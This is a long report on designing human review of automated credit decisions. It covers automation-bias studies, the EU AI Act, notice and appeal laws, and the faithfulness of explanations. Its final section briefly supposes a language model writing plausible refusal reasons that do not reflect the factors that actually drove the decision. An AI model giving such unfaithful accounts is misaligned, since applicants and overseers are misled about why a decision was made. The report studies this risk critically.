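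A model can also become less calibrated over time. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals used routinely without anyone noticing that its calibration had decayed. Even an update that improves a model can disrupt the division of cases between the system and its reviewers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the mammography software on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version, which MASAI used. The lender would have to recheck its thresholds after any such update.

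#### Unusual cases with confident scores

A model can give an extreme score even if its training data included few similar applicants. If a credit agency has mixed up two people's records, the model may give a reliable customer an 85% risk because of somebody else's debts. Under the plain rule, nobody reviews that file, although an underwriter might notice the wrong address within a minute.

Mammography has a version of this problem. In the comparison of software versions, only about 45% of interval cancers received the top score. Under MASAI's rule, more than half would have gone to a single reader, though some of them probably weren't visible yet.

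The lender needs some reasons for review that don't depend on the score, such as documents that contradict each other or an income far outside the range in the training data. It should also send underwriters a random sample of the files that the model would otherwise decide alone. Sampling 50 of the 5,000 safest approvals would cost 2,000 a month. Finding no mistakes in one month's 50 files would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, but finding none in a year's 600 files would lower that limit to about 0.5%.

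#### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Once the model takes the easy files, the remaining ones take longer on average. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* similarly warns that reducing the number of readings isn't the same as reducing the workload. If the lender's estimate of 40 per review came from a mixture of easy and hard files, the remaining files might actually cost 60 each to review. Reviews would then be worth their cost only between 5% and 50%.

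Underwriters who see only borderline files may also lose their sense of what an ordinary applicant looks like. Radiologists in the MASAI trial were shown the risk scores partly so that they would expect few cancers among the low-risk images and more among the high-risk ones. The lender can mix its random sample of clear-cut files into the queue of borderline ones. It should also remeasure how much of the expected loss its underwriters remove, because they may do better or worse on the new mix of files.

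## Design a review in which people can catch errors

The lender's savings from reviews depend on how much of the expected loss its underwriters remove, and 30% was only an assumption. Whether an underwriter gets close to 30% depends on what she sees and when, how long she has, and whether disagreeing with the model causes her trouble. The EU's AI Act covers some of these conditions. Most of the evidence about them comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people wrong advice.

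### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the act sets duties mainly for providers. Its fourth paragraph, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column lists what each might require at the lender.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What an underwriter would need |
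|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The model's error rates for different types of applicant, and somebody to tell when scores look odd |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Practice on files that the model got wrong, and a screen that doesn't open with the word "decline" |
| Interpret the output correctly | The knowledge that 14% means about 14 defaults in 100 such loans, if the model is calibrated |
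| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The power to approve a loan without asking a manager |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A way to halt all automatic letters at once |

The deployer's main duty, set out in Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Regulators in the UK and California also consider the reviewer's knowledge and authority in their tests.

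Neither article sets a minimum time per file, a maximum caseload or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. "Necessary support" should probably include time, since an underwriter with six seconds per file can't use the five abilities. The lender has to work out how much is enough.

In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends training that ends in an assessment. To counter automation bias, it proposes a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether its users notice.

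A test of this kind is more useful than a warning, because people can know about automation bias and still be subject to it. A provider could still argue that it has met the requirement on automation bias by explaining the bias in a manual.

### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

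| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column matters more for a review meant to catch errors. Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion, although the three groups performed almost the same when the suggestions were right. A lender that judged its underwriters only on files where the model was correct wouldn't learn which of them could catch a mistake.

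Sánchez warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the AI system was simulated. Its suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the 40 later cases. And since every image came with a suggestion, the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

Reviewers may also miss errors because they don't look in the right place. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers found 71% of cancers in one condition but only 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. An underwriter might similarly skim the bank statements of an applicant the model has rated low-risk.

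Experience seems to help reviewers resist an AI's false alarms, though it's unclear how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. But each group provided only 30 readings per condition, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect on very experienced readers.

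A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, suggests that training isn't enough to solve the problem. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and put serious errors into three of the six for the other half.

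The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the cases contained errors, so the difference on those cases was probably about twice as large. Using ChatGPT was optional, but according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of both groups used it.

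Part of the difference comes from the good advice the comparison group received, so the trial doesn't show that physicians with wrong advice did worse than they would have with none. The training clearly didn't remove the problem. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

### Should the reviewer decide before seeing the output?

An obvious remedy is *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think*. In the first, participants had to wait for the AI's suggestion. In the second, they saw it only if they asked. In the third, they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it.

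Participants with these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who got only a suggestion and an explanation. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so an employer that chose the screen its staff preferred might choose the one that protects applicants least.

A more recent experiment had the opposite result. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people online to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw the records of 15 students and predicted who would graduate and who would drop out. A simulated AI also gave predictions and was wrong about four of the 15. Some participants saw its prediction immediately (one step), while others had to submit their own answer first (two steps).

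The two-step participants were more likely than the other group to accept wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times as high. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Their first answers were right 67% of the time, and they changed their minds in 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Final accuracy across both groups was 73%, the same as the AI's, so on average people did not improve on the AI's accuracy.

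Spillner and colleagues found this surprising, because they would have expected careless participants to stick to their first answer. They suggest that people who had already put effort into a case became more open to advice about it. The participants were paid £3, their answers had no consequences for any student, and nobody told them during the study whether they were right. An underwriter with ten years' experience may be less willing to change their answer, but this is a guess.

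Studies with professionals are more favourable to the two-step design. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to commit to their own answer first, but this is an improvement only if the AI's advice is wrong. In Everett and colleagues' trial of a custom GPT, clinicians improved whether they gave their own answer before or after seeing the AI's.

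Holmberg and colleagues point out that a reviewer who gives her own view first still has to make sense of a finished answer she had no part in producing, and is now also anchored to her own prediction. They suggest considering designs that automate less, such as software that lists evidence without recommending anything.

The two-step design records what the reviewer thought before the system could influence her. This advantage is more certain than a reduction in automation bias, for which the evidence is too mixed to rely on. Spillner and colleagues point out that only a two-step design shows how often advice changes people's minds. They propose using it to study how people and the system complement each other, and suggest that one step may be better for everyday use later. The lender has an extra reason to keep two steps permanently, because its regulators want to know whether somebody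 considered each file.

### When explanations help

Explanations often make AI advice more convincing without helping reviewers tell good advice from bad. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't fully correct this. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

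In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, half of the participants saw the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's prediction. These explanations had no significant effect on how often participants accepted wrong predictions. They raised reported trust in the system in the two-step design but slightly lowered it in the one-step design, so an explanation that works well in one design may not work in another.

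*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports better results. Participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check.

This probably accounts for much of the disagreement between studies. Suppose the lender's screen displays "income contributed strongly to the score". The underwriter can't check this, however plausible she finds it. If the screen shows that the model used a monthly income of 1,900, she can compare that with the payslips in half a minute and may find that the right figure is 2,900.

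Reviewers may catch more errors when they are warned about a particular case than when they are given an argument for the answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians trained in AI who each got six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

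The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the cues made physicians think harder. The traffic light gave them three other models' assessments of the recommendation, and they could have followed those instead. Errors that researchers insert on purpose may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes by itself. The light would have been green for any mistake that all the models had learned.

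The lender could build a similar warning from the signs it already uses to pick out unusual files, and from its records of where the model has been inaccurate.

### Time, evidence and the cost of disagreeing

The experiments mostly gave people a reasonable amount of time and no reason to prefer one answer. Workplaces often provide neither.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and didn't measure how many errors participants caught with each approach, but they suggest that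 a reviewer with too many cases needs to know which ones to focus on.

Faas and colleagues also cite four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (she isn't exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. An underwriter may be too tired to review her fiftieth file of the day properly, or have little motivation to be careful if her bonus depends on how many files she closes, and more training wouldn't solve either problem.

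For the lender, a few choices follow:

- *Evidence.* If the underwriter sees only the form that went into the model, she has little basis for a different answer. She needs the bank statements and the applicant's own account, and ideally the option of a phone call.
- *Workload.* The lender should plan staffing from the time a proper review takes. If applications rise by half, it should hire, let the queue grow or openly automate more decisions, because otherwise the time per file falls without anybody having decided that it should.
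- *Authority.* An underwriter who needs a manager's consent to approve a recommended decline, but not to refuse it, doesn't have full authority over the decision.
- *Effort.* Agreeing and disagreeing should take about the same amount of work. Otherwise a busy underwriter will disagree only when she is very sure.

Dratsch also suggested, according to RSNA, the North American radiology society, that automation bias falls when users feel accountable for their own decisions. This is plausible, but people have to be accountable for mistakes they make by following the model as well as by overriding it. If a lender investigates every default on a loan that an underwriter approved against the model's advice, but never looks into good applicants she refused on its advice, she is safest if she always agrees with the model.

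### Reviewers can lose their skills

A review that works now may not work in five years, because people who rely on a system get less practice at doing the task themselves. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed *without* AI at Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas.

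The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez reports 1,443 procedures and 19 endoscopists. The drop is serious if it is real, because finding more adenomas reduces the risk of later cancer and death.

But the study was observational, and it compared two periods without a comparison group of similar clinics that never got AI, so something else may have caused the decline. The clinics may have been busier in the later period, for instance, or the patients examined without AI may have had fewer adenomas to find. The result is a reason to watch for loss of skill, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports on a later Norwegian trial, still describes the evidence on this question as scarce.

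The possibility matters more because, in the experiments on wrong advice, very experienced readers were the best at resisting it, and most of them presumably gained their experience before they had AI. If new underwriters only see files with a score attached, the lender may eventually have nobody who can do what its senior staff do now. Deciding before seeing the score gives new underwriters some practice on every file. They also need to find out how their decisions turned out, at least for the loans the lender made.

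### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green (2022) makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues) that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence doesn't support this. If he is right, the policies fail to protect people and make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. An agency can justify an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend by pointing to the official who checks its output, and can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring human oversight can be worse than requiring nothing, because without it the agency would have to defend the algorithm on its merits.

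The official may then become what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Elish's cases include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the public discussion focused on their fatal mistakes, but years of automation had also given pilots little practice for such a moment. The same could happen to an underwriter who approves refusals for years and then misses an obvious error.

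One reply to Green is that the failures come from bad design, which organisations can fix. The traffic-light trial partly supports this. Physicians also differ from the officials Green has in mind, who often have less training and less time. But the two-step design, a plausible improvement from the same literature, made things worse in one experiment. Organisations therefore can't assume that a review works because it is well intended and its screen looks sensible.

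A better reply is Green's own proposal that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works before they use it. He also proposes that the public should be able to review both the justification and the evidence. Wilson and colleagues similarly want people who mention a "human in the loop" to be asked what effect the human has and how they know.

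It can be hard to prove that reviewers catch errors. Serious errors may be so rare that a short trial contains hardly any, and reviewers may be more careful when they know that researchers are watching. Waiting for proof can also do harm if unaided staff make more mistakes than the system would. The evidence required should therefore depend on what the lender claims. If the lender argues that its model is acceptable *because* underwriters catch its errors, it should have to show that they do. If it argues that the model is better than the underwriters anyway, it needs evidence about the model, and shouldn't present the underwriters as a safeguard for accuracy.

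Green's argument applies quite well to the AI Act. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but neither that article nor Article 26(2) requires a deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. A lender could satisfy much of the wording by providing good manuals, a stop button and well-qualified staff, even if those staff miss most of the model's mistakes.

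### The lender's new review

The lender could put this together as follows:

1. The underwriter gets the applicant's documents without the score or the recommendation.
2. She records whether she would approve or decline, and which fact mattered most.
3. The screen then shows the model's estimate, the main figures it used and any warning about the file.
4. If her view conflicts with the model's recommendation, she gets another fifteen minutes, for instance to phone the applicant.
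5. She decides, and gives a reason on the same short form whether she agrees with the model or not. No manager has to approve her decision.

As in the blind comparison, the lender has to mix in files that the model would approve, so that the underwriter can't guess the recommendation. It uses 500 of the riskier approvals. If it already reviewed all 3,000 riskier approvals, as its cost calculation suggested, it wouldn't need to add any files.

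Asking for reasons on both sides equalises the effort and also shows why reviewers follow the model. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and explained any changes to their ratings. Sometimes they changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes only because they trusted it more than themselves. The lender's form should separate these two reasons. An underwriter who writes "I had missed the second loan" has used the model well, but if the reason is repeatedly "the model is probably right", the underwriter has stopped checking it.

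Reading a file still takes twenty minutes. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants who used the two-step process took 19% longer, so the lender allows another four minutes to look at the score and write the reason. Suppose reviewers' first views conflict with the model on 350 files, 300 of them recommended declines (the 15% from the blind comparison) and 50 recommended approvals. The lender's figures are all illustrative.

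| Task | Files | Minutes per file | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file and record a first view | 2,500 | 20 | 833 |
| See the score, decide and give a reason | 2,500 | 4 | 167 |
| Look further into conflicts | 350 | 15 | 88 |
| Total | | | 1,088 |

Reviewing the 2,000 declines alone for twenty minutes each takes 667 hours. If each underwriter can spend 130 hours a month on files, the lender needs about eight underwriters instead of five. At the earlier rate of 40 per twenty minutes, the monthly cost rises from 80,000 to about 130,500.

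Applicants would probably notice the difference. If underwriters switched to the model's recommendation in 35% of conflicts, as participants in the student experiment did, they would still approve about 195 of the 2,000 recommended declines, compared with 40 now. The lender might not gain financially, though. If the 195 loans only broke even and each review of a risky approval saved the 72 estimated earlier, the new review would have a net cost of about 94,500 a month, or 47 per recommended decline. In return, the lender would get decisions that somebody has considered and can answer for.

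It may decide that this is too much. With a budget of 667 hours, it could review about 1,530 files a month this way. It would then be better to review only those files and openly treat the remaining declines as automated decisions, where the law allows them and with the safeguards it requires, than to spread the same hours over every file and claim that a person had checked them all.

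## Tell affected people what was decided and how to contest it

Even a careful underwriter can't see information that is missing from a file. Suppose an applicant earns 1,900 a month from one job and 1,000 from another, but sends payslips only for the first. The model and the underwriter will both assess her on an income of 1,900. Only she can correct this, and she probably won't unless she finds out which figure the lender used.

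### Who needs to know what

| Reader | Task | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Accept the decision, correct it or contest it | What the organisation decided, the main reasons and the figures behind them, the system's role, and how to get a review |
| Reviewer | Reach her own view | The documents, the system's main factors and limitations, and anything the affected person has added |
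| Deployer | Choose the system and use it properly | The provider's instructions, which under Article 13 of the AI Act cover the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and oversight measures |
| Auditor or public | Judge whether the organisation should use the system at all | For the public, the system's owner, purpose, data, risks and place in the process; for an auditor, individual records as well |

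British government departments publish information about their algorithmic tools in a public register. A register entry wouldn't help an applicant who was refused a loan much, because it describes the tool and not her case. Article 13 of the EU AI Act doesn't help her directly either, because the provider gives its instructions to the lender.

### What the law requires at each step

Ideally, a lender tells applicants beforehand that it uses a model. If it refuses an applicant, it tells her the decision and the reasons, shows her the data it used, and lets her correct any mistakes and ask a person to reconsider. Most laws cover only some of these steps.

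| Law | Before use | After an unfavourable decision | Correction and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | For solely automated decisions, information about the logic involved | An explanation on request | Correction of data; for automated decisions that rely on a contract or consent, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| EU AI Act | Notice that the deployer uses a high-risk system | An explanation on request | No separate right |
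| UK GDPR | Privacy notice | For solely automated decisions, information about the decision | Correction of data; for solely automated decisions, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| California's regulations | Detailed notice | An explanation on request | An opt-out or a human appeal |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Short notice, which can be a public posting | A notice within 30 days | Correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable |
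| US Regulation B (credit) | None | Specific reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | None |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Description in the privacy policy | No new duty | No new right |

The UK safeguards are in force, but the ICO's guidance on them, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is still a draft.

#### Notice before use

California requires the most detail. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the notice must cover which personal information affects the output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, what the human does, and how the business will decide if the person opts out. In Colorado, a prominent link near the application form is enough.

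Australia's new duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, is weaker. Organisations must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and the kinds of personal information the programs use. A loan applicant could learn from the policy that a lender automates refusals, but not why it refused her.

Notice before a decision lets people apply elsewhere if they prefer. It can't replace notice after the decision, because nobody knows beforehand which facts will matter.

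#### The decision and its reasons

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires creditors who refuse credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Citing "internal standards" or a score that was too low isn't enough.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that these rules also apply to complex models. It has since withdrawn many guidance documents, including 67 in May 2025, so the lender should check the status of any circular before citing it. The underlying duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, and withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal either.

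Colorado also requires a plain-language description of the model's role and instructions for finding out the model's name, version and developer, and where the data came from. The lender can put all of this in its federal notice. The August draft of the state's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have let creditors who send a federal notice add only the instructions and an explanation of the applicant's rights. The act itself seems to require the description too, so including it would be safer.

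The adopted rules may differ from the August text, which the Department has revised twice. According to Moore & Van Allen, the adopted rules become final 20 days after publication. Crenshaw had asked for at least twelve months to comply and complained that the Department hadn't estimated the costs. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, so the lender's declines qualify even if underwriters read every file. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and it will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

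For personal loans, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, already does more. If a credit assessment involves automated processing, applicants can ask for an explanation, give their own view and have a person reconsider the decision. Lenders must tell rejected applicants about their right to a human assessment, even if they don't ask.

#### Data and correction

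Colorado's act lets people correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant with two jobs could therefore challenge the income of 1,900 but not the 14% estimate the model derived from it. The August draft dealt with this by requiring the company to repeat the decision process with the corrected data.

It also required companies to name every source of personal data, including intermediaries. If a credit agency has mixed up two people, for example, the applicant has to know which agency to write to. If the company got the data from somebody else and had no documents to support it, the applicant would only have to say it was wrong.

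#### Human review

Under Colorado's act, *meaningful human review* requires a person with the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors.

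This standard is demanding, but the company has to meet it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft put the burden of proof on the company and presumed that review was reasonable if the person faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. A personal loan probably wouldn't qualify. PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules specify when a company may decline a request.

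One example in the August draft fits poorly with the act. A shop refuses a customer a store card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended, sees that the customer's credit score was below the limit, and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. It is hard to see how this reviewer considers primary evidence or avoids defaulting to the output. The same check would uphold the refusal of the applicant with two jobs, because the lender's model also worked as intended.

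California gives businesses a choice between letting people opt out of the automated process and offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) points out that an opt-out in practice requires a workable process without the technology. Many businesses will probably prefer the appeal, since they then need a person only for people who appeal. The lender's personal loans are mostly exempt, but its hiring may not be.

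### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts the leading European case on explanations. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision, or at least to explain adequately why it couldn't.

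When Vienna's authorities had to enforce that finding, it was unclear what the agency had to send her. The Court of Justice ruled on this in February 2025 (C-203/22). In a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, it held that people can ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

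The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must accurately describe what the system did with this person's data, not just how credit scoring works in general. This is hard to do for some models.

The agency had also relied on trade secrets. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). The Court rejected an Austrian rule under which business secrets generally defeated the right of access. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) concludes that laws and practices need revising if they treat trade secrets as an automatic reason to refuse an explanation.

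This ruling requires a more substantive explanation than Colorado's act does, but only when the affected person asks for one. Under Colorado's act, people receive a notice without having to ask.

### Two letters to the same applicant

The lender might write this to the applicant with two jobs:

> Thank you for your application. After careful consideration, we are unable to offer you a loan because you did not meet our lending criteria. We may use automated tools to assess applications. Please contact customer services if you have any questions.

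She can do almost nothing with this letter. It also breaks Regulation B, because "lending criteria" isn't a specific reason. A better letter is only a little longer. Its figures are illustrative, and it leaves out the standard wording that US law requires, such as the name of the agency that supervises the lender.

| Sentence in the letter | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| On 4 March 2027 we declined your application for a loan of 10,000. | Identify the decision and work out the deadlines |
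| Our software estimated a 14% chance that you would default, and it recommends declining above 9.1%. | See what the software contributed and how far she was from the limit |
| An underwriter read your documents before seeing this estimate and also decided to decline. | Hold the lender to its claim that a person considered her file |
| Your debt payments, including this loan, would be 720 a month, or 38% of the income of 1,900 on your payslips. | Check both figures and notice that her second job is missing |
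| Our credit agency, whose address is below, reported two missed card payments last summer. | Dispute the record with the agency, or explain what happened |
| With an income of 2,600 and everything else unchanged, the estimate would have been below 9.1%. | Judge whether it is worth sending more payslips |
| You can see and correct the data we used at the link below. | Find errors that the letter doesn't mention |
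| You can ask for a review there until 3 May. A different underwriter, who can approve the loan, will consider anything you add and reply with reasons within 45 days. | Put new evidence to somebody who can change the result |

Her actual income is 2,900, so her debt payments would be about 25% of it, and the model would have recommended approval. She can tell from the letter that she has a good case.

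The legal minimum is lower than this. Colorado's August draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B likewise doesn't require creditors to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter that listed the reasons as "income and payment history" might therefore be lawful, but she wouldn't learn from it that the lender had missed a third of her income.

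Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes how Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made this point to the Department in October. Telling a job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" gives her nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, she can question the record, the criterion or how the employer applied it. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. The lender can report both, because its underwriters record which fact mattered most to them before they see the score.

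### Do people understand these notices?

There is little good evidence on this. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people loan decisions with different combinations of explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Participants rated the information they received as fairer when it included an explanation, and the procedure as fairer when the result could be contested. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

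But this study measured how fair the decisions seemed. A friendly letter could make a decision seem fair and still leave readers unable to say why they were refused. The participants also weren't real applicants who needed the money.

The lender can test its letters cheaply by giving one to 20 people who don't work in finance and asking them why the lender refused the loan, which fact they would check first and how they would get a review. If one reader in ten misunderstands something, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

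### Objections to telling people more

Lenders worry that applicants will use disclosed reasons to manipulate later decisions. An applicant who knows that an income of 2,600 would have been enough has a reason to claim 2,600. This is a problem for anything the lender takes on trust, but less so for income, because the lender asks for payslips. If applicants can easily fake a factor, it was a poor basis for refusing people even before the lender disclosed it. It is harder to deal with factors that applicants can change without becoming safer borrowers, such as the number of cards they hold, and the lender might have to update its model more often if it discloses them. Fraud checks need more secrecy, and Colorado doesn't require disclosures that would compromise fraud prevention programmes required by law.

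Trade secrets are a weaker reason for saying little to an individual. The better letter contains no formula or weights, and a competitor would learn hardly anything from it. Someone with thousands of these letters might be able to reconstruct part of the model, so the lender has a stronger case for refusing bulk requests. Colorado also lets companies withhold trade secrets, but they have to tell the person they have done so. Unlike the EU's procedure, Colorado's act doesn't require them to show the secret to anyone who could check the claim.

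Too much information can also make a notice less useful. Participants in the loan study raised this concern, and the commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A model with 200 inputs could produce a list that few people would read. The usual solution is to put the decision, the main reasons and how to request a review on one page, with a link to the rest. The lender still has to choose the main reasons honestly, since it could easily leave the one most likely to cause a complaint off that page.

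### Review on request reaches only those who ask

A lender might conclude that it can refuse people automatically and let them appeal. If 5% of the 2,000 applicants refused each month asked for a review, staff would have 100 files to read instead of 2,000. At twenty minutes a file, that would take about 33 hours a month instead of 667.

But underwriters who read the files without the score would approve about 300 of the 2,000. If the people who ask are typical, about 15 of those 300 get their loan. Even if everybody who asked were among the 300, the other 200 would still be refused a loan that an underwriter would have approved. People who ask are also likely to have more time, better command of the language and more confidence in dealing with a bank than those who don't, and these are weak evidence of who deserves a loan.

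One advantage of a review on request over a review before the decision is that the applicant can add missing information. No underwriter would have found the second job by rereading the original file. The two kinds of review catch different errors, so the lender needs both if it can afford them.

Under Colorado's August draft, companies would suspend an unfavourable outcome during the review where possible. This would help someone whose bank is about to close her account, but a person refused a loan would still go without the money for up to 45 days.

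Colorado now relies heavily on affected people to ask about decisions. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) explain in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the new act dropped the earlier law's duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with its requirements for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so refused applicants can't sue under it if the notice they receive is useless. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to correct fixable violations.

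The lender can at least make asking easy. The August draft required companies to accept requests at any hour and in few steps, and barred them from requiring people to open a new account. The lender could go further by putting a short form in the letter with the figures it used filled in, so that the applicant only has to cross out 1,900 and write 2,900.

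## Give reasons that are true of the system

A refusal letter can be specific and easy to read and still give reasons that had little to do with the decision. If the lender had a language model write its letters, the model could produce a sensible paragraph about debt and income for almost any refused applicant. An explanation is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, and *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the output. A faithful explanation may sound absurd. If a model gave worse scores to people who filled in the form in capital letters, for example, the lender would need to know.

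*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each stated step has to matter to the answer. The answer has to depend on the stated steps, not on something else. The explanation has to include every critical factor, though it needn't describe every calculation. The steps should be sound as reasoning, but this condition is less strict because a model may really have reasoned badly.

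### The model's reasons and the lender's reasons

An explanation can describe the model accurately and still give the wrong reason for the decision. Suppose the model rates an applicant as high risk mainly because of missed payments. The underwriter reads the file before seeing the estimate and declines the application because the applicant's work contract ends in three months. If the letter mentions only the missed payments, the applicant may spend weeks disputing them and never send the renewed contract that would have changed the decision.

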